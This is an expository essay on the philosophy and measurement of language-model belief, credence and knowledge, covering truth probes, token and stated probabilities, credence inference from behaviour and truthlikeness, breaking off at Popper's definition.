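# Whether a learned model's partial and revisable representations can be true, or count as knowledge

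## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on text that people wrote. The training text is enormous, but it leaves most things out, contains mistakes and goes out of date, so any picture of the world a model takes from it will be partial. The picture is also revisable, because further training or a document that a user supplies in conversation can change it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether such a picture, or any part of it, can be true when so much information is missing, and whether a true part can count as knowledge. A historian working from a damaged archive faces a similar problem, and much of the vocabulary for the question comes from philosophy written about people.

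### Training, tokens and activations

A language model is a neural network, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026): layers of simple units with connections between them, where each connection has a numerical weight. The network works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one,

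$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

and it generates text by picking a next token from these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and computing again.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to that token. The error is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 3.00 when $p$ is 0.05. The algorithm repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. It never compares a sentence with the world. If most passages that give a town's population use an outdated figure, then predicting the outdated figure lowers the error.

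A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. They cannot hold all of the training text, because a model can memorise only a limited amount. A fact can be missing from the weights because nobody wrote it down or because training failed to retain it. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt. Researchers who study what a model represents mostly look at its activations, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them.

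This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Many recent models go through another stage that trains them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training on rankings can favour factual accuracy if the raters prefer it, but their preferences are an imperfect guide to the facts. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that non-expert raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a user's mistake to one that disappoints the user.

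The objective used to train a model doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of inferring that it does the redescription fallacy. Some people make this inference when they conclude from all this that truth is irrelevant to a model's answers, and that a user who asks for the capital of Spain is really asking which words usually follow that question in written English. The inference also ignores the later training. Millière and Buckner conclude only that one has to examine a trained model to find out whether it represents Spain at all.

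### A town of 50,212 people

Suppose that a town has exactly 50,212 inhabitants and that the records of it in a model's training text are incomplete. A user puts some questions to the model, with these results:

| What the model gives | How it stands to the facts | Sense of "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| "50,000" for the population | False as it stands, 212 too low | Approximate |
| "Between 40,000 and 60,000" for the population | True | Coarse |
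| 0.8 for the town's having a railway station | The town has one or it does not | Uncertain |
| Nothing on the mayor | There is no claim to compare | Incomplete |

People use "partial" for all four, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion because each raises a different question about truth.

The figure of 50,000 is off by 0.42%. A traveller would not care, though an official drawing up the electoral roll might. It seems plainly better than 5,000, yet both are false, and on the ordinary view falsehood has no degrees. So if 50,000 is better, some measure other than truth must explain the difference, and it is not obvious what that measure should be or whether scoring well on it counts in a claim's favour.

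With the range of 40,000 to 60,000 the worry runs the other way. The claim is true, and it would have stayed true had the population been 41,000 or 59,000. It admits 20,001 whole numbers, of which one is right. A model could make itself safer still by widening the range, and "between one and ten billion" would be true of practically any town on Earth. What needs explaining here is how much a truth is worth when it rules out so little. (One could also describe the range as incomplete, since it is silent on where in the interval the figure lies. It does answer the question that the user asked, though, which the silence about the mayor does not.)

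It is harder to say whether the 0.8 is true, because the presence or absence of a station does not by itself make the number true or false. We can ask whether the claims to which a model gives 0.8 turn out true about 80% of the time, which is a question of calibration, or whether 0.8 was a sensible figure given the records. Revision is also easiest to see in this number, since an old timetable that lists the town might justify raising it to 0.95 even though nothing about the station has changed.

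If a model represents nothing about the mayor, that omission doesn't make its other representations false. Having no representation of the mayor differs from representing the office as vacant and from giving two candidates a probability of 0.5 each. The gap matters when someone assumes the model's picture is complete. Because a language model can always continue a text, a question about the mayor may well produce a name. If that name is plausible but false, it is a hallucination and makes the incomplete picture wrong.

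### Truth, and what can have it

A claim is true when it agrees with the facts. The model's answer "between 40,000 and 60,000" is true because 50,212 people live in the town, whether or not anyone has counted them and whatever led the model to give it. Pragmatist philosophers instead define truth as what inquiry would settle on in the end, so the standard for a claim made today depends on investigations that nobody has finished.

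On either account, one needs to know what a string of words means before asking whether it is true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this an explicit step, in which something must determine an output's content before the output is a statement about the world that can be true or false. A person who gives the town's population as 50,000 usually means "about 50,000", and that claim is true. In the example, the output uses the same words about the same town but means exactly 50,000, so it is false.

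Sentences can be true, and internal states may be too. Stone and Stojnić argue that questions about a chatbot's language and questions about the chatbot itself are more separate than one might expect. A sentence on a screen could be true even if nothing inside the system stood for the town. Asking about the system's internal states requires the notion of a representation. As a starting point, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, take a representation to be an internal state that has content or stands in for something, typically a part of the environment. They found that researchers vary in how strictly they use the word. On the loosest usage, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. On a stricter usage, the system must also use the state. The stricter usage is the relevant one for truth. In this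 sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses for that reason. Its content is how it presents the world as being, which determines when it is right and when it is wrong. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of error, which a mere effect such as a raised heart rate is not.

### Belief and credence

To believe something is to take it to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the common philosophical definition of a belief as a mental state that expresses an attitude towards the truth of a proposition, and notes that philosophers disagree about what makes something a belief. Representationalists look for the internal state that constitutes the belief, so for the town they would want to find something in the activations that stands for the station. Dispositionalists define belief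 by its correspondence to behaviour, so they would want to see what the model does when a user asks for help planning a journey to the town.

Belief also comes in degrees. Bayesian epistemology, the approach that *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) takes, measures these degrees as probabilities between 0 and 1, called credences. The model's 0.8 for the railway station is meant as a credence.

A model's credence in a claim is different from the token probabilities that the network computes. The model could open its reply about the station with "Yes", "It does" or "There is", which all affirm the same thing. The probability is spread over these openings, so no single token's probability gives the credence. Their sum doesn't give it either, since it partly reflects how people tend to phrase answers. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that nobody can infer the credence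 in what a string means from the string's probability. Keeling and Street distrust the other methods too. For example, if a user asks the model for a number, randomness in how the model generates text affects the reply.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, accept that any one reply is noisy and look for a credence that underlies many replies. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly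 in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. They also found that the probabilities capable models state outright are fairly good measurements of the inferred number.

In the town example, this would mean that a model with a credence of 0.8 outputs a probability near 0.8 and accepts a bet on the station that is worth taking at any chance above one in three. Such agreement makes it useful to speak of a credence, but it is not evidence that the town has a station, since a model can be consistent across 16 requests and wrong in all of them.

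### Knowledge

*From Evidence to Belief* gives the three traditional conditions for knowledge: what a person knows must be true, and the person must believe it and have justification for it. Justification need not be very intellectual. In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model with no access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday. Even if the package does arrive then, the assertion was unjustified.

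Most philosophers now add that the person must not be right by luck. Suppose that the records behind "between 40,000 and 60,000" describe a different town with the same name, which happens to be about the same size. The claim is true and the records look like good support for it, but it is right only by luck. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports a related case from practice: a language model recommended a change to a program, and the program did run faster, but not for the reason the model gave. The paper uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between a performance that is merely accurate and one that is apt, meaning that it succeeds through competence.

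The results from the town have trouble with different conditions on this list. The figure "50,000" is false, so it can't be knowledge if only what is true can be known, a principle called factivity that some philosophers would relax. The range is true, so whether it counts as knowledge depends on how the model arrived at it. The station result may not meet the belief condition, because 0.8 is well short of conviction and the traditional analysis does not say how high a credence must be to count as belief. For the mayor, there is nothing that could count as knowledge.

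### The main positions

The most sceptical position is that a model's representations and outputs are neither true nor false. As Stone and Stojnić set it out for language, the argument is that meaningful speech requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions, so their words mean nothing and express no proposition that could be true. They reject the premise that meaning requires this intention. They hold that social conventions and the mechanics of language production already give "Madrid is the capital of Spain" its ordinary meaning, even if no mind is behind it.

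Others accept that a model can get part of the world right but deny that this amounts to knowledge. In their 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson compare a language model to a map or an abacus, where any knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. They also argue that prediction is the wrong kind of ability for knowledge. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red may predict the next one perfectly without any idea that a traffic light outside is producing them.

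A middle position is that models have knowledge of a limited or new kind. Yildirim and Paul, to whom that letter replies, proposed "instrumental knowledge", which they tie to success at producing the right next token within a task. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues for tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires a structure inside the system that the rule describes and that causes the behaviour. Behaviour that happens to fit the rule is not enough, but the rule need not be stored explicitly, as in a database. Her evidence includes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a network's stored association so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The network's later outputs were consistent with the change and put the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. Budding calls such evidence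 preliminary and acknowledges a dispute over whether "knowledge" is the right word.

Finally, some hold that models know things in the ordinary sense. Cappelen and Dever (2025) observe that these systems answer questions, and argue that they must therefore have the whole network of states that answering presupposes in people, including belief and knowledge. Millière and Buckner report the worry that outputs can shift with the wording of a prompt, which suggests that there may be no stable belief to qualify as knowledge. If one phrasing of the question about the town produced "between 40,000 and 60,000" and another produced "under 10,000", it would be hard to say which the model believed. This worry has less force than it did, at least for the strongest systems, because Smolin and Wilder found that such effects were substantially reduced in the most capable models they tested.

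## When an internal state says something, and when the model believes it

A model can't believe that the town has a railway station unless something inside it is about the town. The definition of a representation doesn't specify what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another.

### Correlation and the disjunction problem

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recount the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1987 objection to the obvious view that an internal state stands for whatever it correlates with best. Suppose a pattern of activations appears when there is a dog in front of a system and seldom appears otherwise, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. Most people would say the system mistakenly represents the horse as a dog. But the pattern correlates even better with the wider category "dog, or horse in poor light", so on this view it stands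 for that category, and the system was right about the horse. Widening the content in the same way would remove any other error, so no state could ever be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

A further difficulty is that the dog causes the state only through intermediate steps. Light reflects off the dog and forms an image on the retina (or on a camera's sensor), and the state correlates with the light and the image at least as well as it does with the dog. Correlation alone therefore gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

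For a language model the chain is even longer, because it runs through people who wrote things down. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a prompt mentions the town. The pattern correlates with the town, the letters in its name and the passages about it in the training text. If another town has the same name, prompts about that town may trigger the pattern too. Then either the model has confused the two towns or the pattern stands for both, and the correlations are the same in both cases.

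Landau and Keren use this point against the claim that large models are converging on one picture of reality, since similar activations in two models don't show what the activations in either are about. They also report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and a given property grows as models get larger. So a researcher who searches a larger network for a state that tracks population is more likely to find one that correlates with it only by chance.

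### Function, Swampman and training

Teleosemantics is the theory that a state's content depends on its function. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to pump, and a state's function can likewise be to indicate dogs even when a horse triggers it. In the classical versions, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, evolution supplies the function. If a state spread through a population because it helped animals respond to dogs, it represents dogs, and a horse that triggers it in poor light produces an error.

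A trained network has a history in which an algorithm kept the changes that reduced its errors, even though the network didn't evolve. If a network learned to classify photographs from labels people supplied, training shaped its "dog" state to match the label "dog", so the state is wrong when a horse triggers it.

A language model is a harder case because its first stage of training measures error against text. Suppose a state in the model supplies an outdated figure for the town's population because most passages give that figure. The state is false if its function is to indicate the population, but correct if its function is to indicate what the passages give. Training favoured the state for matching the passages, and matching the town helped only where the passages were accurate. One could reply that the passages agree because they describe the same town, so the town partly explains why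 the state was useful. That reply seems right for a fact that many people have checked independently, but it is weaker for a figure that everyone copied from one old census.

Donald Davidson's Swampman, a thought experiment from 1987, raises a problem for any account of content that relies on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate behaves exactly as the original would, but it has no evolutionary past, so on classical teleosemantics its states have no content. Similarly, suppose someone fills a file with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's weights exactly. The two models would give the same answers to every prompt, but on this account only the trained one would contain representations.

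Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory Landau and Keren favour, agrees that Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears. But Shea holds that they acquire content as Swampman deals with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On his theory, functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution.

On this view, a trained language model doesn't need an evolutionary past to have content, since training is a form of learning from feedback. The random copy starts with no content, and ordinary conversation might not supply any, because its weights stay fixed. It would need further training, or a developer who tested it and kept it because its answers were good. This result is strange, but no one will ever come across such a file. For real models, Shea's view has the more practical consequence that the kind of feedback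 matters. When raters reward a model for giving the town's current population, the feedback concerns the town as well as the passages. How later parts of the network use a state also matters, so researchers have to trace its effects before they can settle what it represents. Landau and Keren hold that claims that models represent the structure of reality still lack this support.

### Sentences and maps

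Even when a state has content, it need not be true or false in the way that a sentence is. The sentence "The station is north of the river" is either true or false. A street map that puts the station 200 metres too far east is wrong about the station but may be right about everything else, and few people would call the whole map false. A sentence can also express things that an ordinary map can't, such as that the town has either a station or a bus depot. A missing station symbol is ambiguous, because it means there is no station if the map is complete but means nothing if the map is a rough sketch.

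Some representations in networks look more like maps than sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites experiments in which researchers recovered the state of the board in the game Othello from a network's activations. Suppose that a network's internal board is right about 62 of the 64 squares. As a map, it is 97% accurate. A single sentence describing all 64 squares this way would be false, but if each square had its own sentence, 62 of them would be true. So we have to decide which claims to read off such a state before asking whether they are true, or whether the model believes them, since belief is always belief in a particular claim.

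### From representation to belief

A person can represent something without believing it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. The imagining is not defective just because it is false, but a belief with the same content would be, even if it made the person more confident in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and other representational states have other standards.

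Hofweber and colleagues argue from this that base models generally have no beliefs. A base model's internal states are there to help it predict text. They may include a detailed model of the world, but if a simpler, less accurate world model predicted the text better, its inaccuracy would not count as a defect. Later training can change this. When raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a camera feed, or training text that developers selected for its truth, might have the same effect. They also acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

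The argument about base models may also apply to humans. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and that we track the truth, in some domains, as a by-product. If selection for predicting text prevents truth from being the standard for a model's states, it is hard to see why selection for reproductive fitness doesn't prevent it from being the standard for ours. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain where the human standard comes from, and their explanation might apply to some base models too.

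Herrmann and Levinstein take a more practical approach. They offer four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and gives the same result when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning.
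- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output, in the way that a belief would guide behaviour.

They look inside the model because they thought in 2024 that its behaviour gave too little evidence. An experimenter can give a person a reason to report their real credence by paying them for good forecasts, but there is no obvious way to pay a language model. However, researchers can read and alter every number in the network.

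### Testing a truth probe

The usual tool for looking inside is a probe. To build a simple one, researchers run a set of true and false sentences through a model and record its activations for each. If $h$ is the list of activations for a sentence, they fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The probe never sees the sentences themselves. If it also works on sentences that were absent from its training set, the activations carry information that separates the true ones from the false ones. It doesn't follow that the probe has found a belief.

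In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that reached high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in sentences containing "not".

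Adding negations to the data deals with one such confusion, but others are harder to remove. Researchers can only score a probe on claims whose truth is settled, and settled truths tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would score well but give misleading answers on disputed questions like those in economics, where people most want to know what the model believes.

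Researchers can test a probe's coherence without knowing the answers. Its values for "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should add up to one, though nobody knows which is true. In 2022 Burns and colleagues used this idea to look for a feature of the activations that gave consistent values to statements and their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method too failed when they rephrased the negations. Even a perfectly coherent feature might have represented something other than truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement, because that can also behave consistently under negation.

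The evidence is mildly against uniformity. A probe of this kind finds a direction in activation space along which true sentences lie further than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that this direction sometimes differed between closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. They suggested, as one explanation, that a model may represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth.

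Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention. For example, if someone edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should start to predict "is" instead of "are". Marks and Tegmark tried something similar with truth. They asked a model whether statements were true or false, shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction and measured the effect on its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein would like to see the effect extend beyond such answers. If the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" is a belief, pushing it towards falsity should make the model less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. They noted that nobody had comprehensive tests of this kind, because researchers didn't know enough about how a model as a whole turns its beliefs into output.

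A probe that passes only the accuracy test may not have found the model's beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that it could instead be detecting the model's desires, if those happened to correlate with the truth. These probing experiments also date from 2022 and 2023, and models have improved a great deal since then. A better model might represent truth more cleanly, but the proof by Gröger and colleagues suggests that it would also contain more chance correlations that could mislead a probe. A failed probe doesn't show that a model has no beliefs either, because researchers may have probed the wrong part of the model.

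### Token probabilities as credences

A model's credence is harder to locate than an all-or-nothing belief. Its token probabilities are an inviting place to look because they are already numbers between 0 and 1. Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of this idea that avoids the simplest objections. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", to get $as(p)$. They do the same for every way of dissenting to get $ds(p)$. The credence is then

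$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is the claim that the town has a station. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent, and 0.25 to replies that do neither, such as saying that it cannot discuss such matters. Its credence in $p$ is $0.60/0.75 = 0.8$. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent keeps evasive replies from lowering the credence.

Keeling and Street reject this formula. Replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" neither affirm nor deny the claim outright, but they express an attitude towards it. The formula counts "yes" because of what it means, so it seems arbitrary to ignore "probably". But if "probably" is included, and a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", the percentages and the words express confidence on two different scales, with no obvious way to merge them. Hofweber and colleagues would leave such phrases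 out because they want to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and that question loses its point if the expressions help to define the credence. This is a fair reason for keeping the two apart, but it does not show that the remaining probabilities measure credence.

Another problem is that rewording the question can change the token probabilities. "Does the town have a station?" and "Is it true that the town has a station?" can produce different ones, and Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose between them.

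Wagner and Abend (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Express Your Doubts*. They argue that what token probabilities measure depends on how the model was trained and prompted, and that it need not be how likely an event is. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If a model is continuing a story about the coin, its probability for "heads" should match how often writers put "heads" in such a passage, and they may favour the word for reasons unrelated to coins. If a user asks the model to predict the toss, it will be right most often if it always answers "heads", so the ideal probability of that answer is 1. Neither probability is the 0.6 that a user would want if they were asking for the chance of heads.

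Experiments have shown the gap between text and world. Wagner and Abend cite a 2021 finding by Paik and colleagues that language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model's probabilities also depend on the mix of people who might be writing. If 10% of the population believes that the Earth is flat, a model that matched the population's answers would assert it about one time in ten. That figure reflects how common the belief is, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that the Earth is flat, and it needn't be anyone's credence.

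Defenders of the formula can point out that later training for truthfulness probably narrows the gap, because it moves a model away from copying speakers and towards giving correct answers. But this training also pushes the probability of the best answer towards 1, even when the model's evidence is weak. Wagner and Abend think this explains much of the overconfidence researchers report when they treat token probabilities as confidence.

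### Stated percentages

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write a probability in its answer. When a user asks for the chance of heads, "60%" is the accurate reply, so the pressure to pick the most likely outcome no longer distorts the result. They concede that the probabilities models state are often unreliable, though in one comparison they cite, these were more reliable than token probabilities. They attribute the unreliability to faults in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training can improve, whereas they think token probabilities measure the wrong thing.

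Because models generate text partly at random, Keeling and Street don't trust a single stated figure. Asking the same question many times and looking at the spread helps, but the spread depends on settings the user controls, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at a temperature of 1, it gives "yes" about 0.94 at 0.5 and about 0.67 at 2. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the different probabilities presumably don't reflect different beliefs.

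Keeling and Street think you can avoid this distortion by using the training temperature, usually 1, and sampling from the full set of tokens. They still want a reason to think the resulting spread reflects a credence. A model could learn to write "80%" where a careful expert would, without having a credence of 0.8 in anything.

### A credence inferred from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder try to supply such a reason by checking whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions. They gave nine models 16 requests about each patient, game or experiment. In three of these, they asked the model to judge how likely something was, once as a numerical probability, once as a range and once as a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, they asked it to make a decision.

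One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen a patient. The other 12 were four problems, each in three versions that should lead to the same choice. For example, in one version a model might have to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, it could accept a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In the third, missing a case carried four times the penalty of an unnecessary test. Anyone who wants the best average result should act in all three at a credence of 0.2 or above. The general threshold is $1/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the gain in the bet or the ratio of the penalties. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for $r$.

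They then assumed that a single credence $z$ lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For decision $j$, the probability that the model acts is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act}_j)}{1-P(\text{act}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the point at which the model becomes more likely than not to act, and how sharply its behaviour changes there. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher credence can only make action more likely. Without this restriction, a single number could be made to encode almost any pattern of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the judgements.

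For highly capable models, $z$ accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers, and across all nine models the results broadly followed general capability. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible curve brought a detectable improvement, so the data gave no reason to assume a state more complicated than a single degree of belief.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two versions of the decision problems, or on two domains, and predicted decisions in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, but became much less accurate for weaker ones. The weaker models also tended to need a higher credence to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action not described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but that the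 degrees don't work as probabilities.

The results also support Wagner and Abend's preference for stated probabilities. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers combined. The method partly builds in this agreement, because it uses the stated probability to set the scale of $z$. But it does not build in the link to decisions, so a model that wrote careful-sounding percentages with no connection to its choices would have failed.

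Whether $z$ counts as a belief depends on one's theory of belief. Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On that theory, they have direct evidence of belief. Someone who thinks belief requires an internal state will find this evidence less convincing, since a medical risk calculator with a decision rule attached might also pass the kidney test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. But the results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 reason for setting behaviour aside, because the behaviour of capable models has turned out to have a good deal of structure.

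### Probabilities that fail to add up

If a model has a credence of 0.7 that the town has a station, its credence that there is no station should be 0.3. Suppose it is 0.6 instead. The model would then pay 70p for a ticket that returns £1 if there is a station, and 60p for one that returns £1 if there isn't. It would spend £1.30 on the two tickets and receive exactly £1, whether or not there is a station.

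Hofweber and colleagues prefer an argument from accuracy, which James Joyce published in 1998. Accuracy can be measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities given and the outcomes (1 or 0), where lower is better. With a credence of 0.7 that there is a station and 0.6 that there isn't, the score is 0.225 if there is one and 0.325 if there isn't. Lowering both credences by 0.15 makes them add up to one and improves the scores to 0.2025 and 0.3025. Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the probability axioms, there is another set that obeys them and is closer to the truth however things turn out. Anything that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues apply this to models that developers have trained to be truthful, but not to base models, whose contradictory training text gives them no such reason.

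Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested how closely two current systems meet the requirement. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a language model with openly available weights, which they ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. An item might be a pair of sentences, with labels for whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

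| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Qwen3.8-27B rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs when measured by its token probabilities. The word "not" wasn't the only cause, since the model also gave too little probability to "the label is one of the other two", which means the same thing. Its stated probabilities were far more coherent, but when they were wrong, the errors tended to be large. Jev was the most coherent on average, but random variation between repeated calls explained only about a fifth of its error. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average,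 when they should have added up to 1 because exactly one label could apply.

These figures are evidence against using token probabilities to measure credence, at least for this model without reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the model has no credences. Under Hofweber and colleagues' definition, incoherent credences are still credences, and a model with them is irrational in the way people often are. For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence is a matter of degree, so a model whose answers fall short of coherence by a few hundredths could still have belief-like states, while one that regularly rejects both a claim and its negation would be a poor candidate. Newer models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly one.

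### Whose belief it is

This leaves open what the believer is. "The model" could mean a set of weights, which millions of conversations share, or the weights together with the text of one conversation. It could also mean a persona, a character that a model takes on, such as a helpful assistant or a stationmaster in a story. These three can differ in what they believe. If a user pastes in an old timetable that lists the town, the credence in that conversation may rise to 0.95 without changing the weights or any other conversation. If the user asks for a story, the stationmaster may be certain that the station exists because the plot depends on it.

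Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates differ from one conversation to another, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They chose 30 cases in each domain and had each model reason about each case five times without settling on a number. They then drew five separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning, for a total of 750 estimates per model in each domain. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Estimates that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict those that followed another, but estimates from the same piece were usually better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin.

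The weights seem to carry something that different conversations have in common, and the text of each conversation adds to it or changes it. If the model's credence about the station is 0.7 in one conversation and 0.9 in another, someone who reports it as 0.8 is giving an average that matches neither.

Even the average may mislead for a base model, if its probabilities reflect a mix of possible writers who disagree. A persona avoids this problem because a single character can have a consistent outlook. Smolin and Wilder list personas among the candidates. Their method could test the idea by checking whether answers given in one persona predict each other better than they predict answers given in another, but their experiment compared only different runs of reasoning.

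## Incomplete truths, approximations and closeness to the truth

Since the early 1960s, philosophers have tried to say what makes one false answer better than another, such as 50,000 rather than 5,000 for the town's population. Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is how close a claim or theory, whether true or false, comes to the whole truth about its subject.

### True as far as it goes

Here, "the whole truth" means the whole truth about one matter. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie starts with a question and its complete answers. If the question is how many people live in a town, each whole number is a complete answer, and only the actual population, say 50,212, is true. An incomplete answer, such as "between 40,000 and 60,000", leaves several complete answers open. It is wholly true if one of them is the correct answer, and a later count would then add to it without correcting it.

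Suppose a town has 50,212 residents. The estimates "between 40,000 and 60,000" and "between one and ten billion" are both true, but the first is closer to the whole truth. Probability doesn't capture this difference, because the wider range is true whenever the narrower one is, and so is at least as probable. A tautology, such as "The town has a station or it doesn't", is certain but tells us nothing about the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* describes the contrast between probability and truthlikeness as one between seeming true and being similar to the truth. Until someone counts the residents, "exactly 50,212" is less probable than the ranges that contain it, even though no answer is closer to the whole truth. A model that replaces a range with a figure takes a greater risk of error but may come closer to the truth.

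Vagueness is also different from closeness to the truth. If Alan is exactly 179 cm tall, "Alan is 178 cm tall" is clearly false but close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague, and one might call it true to some degree, but it gives much less of the truth about his height.

### Popper's definition and why it fails

The philosopher of science Karl Popper believed that science aims at truth and that its theories are very likely false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that anyone who holds both views and believes in scientific progress must hold that some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

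Popper's definition compares what follows logically from each theory. Let $A_T$ be the set of true consequences of theory $A$, and $A_F$ the set of its false ones. Then $A$ is at least as close to the truth as $B$ when

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad\text{and}\quad A_F \subseteq B_F.$$

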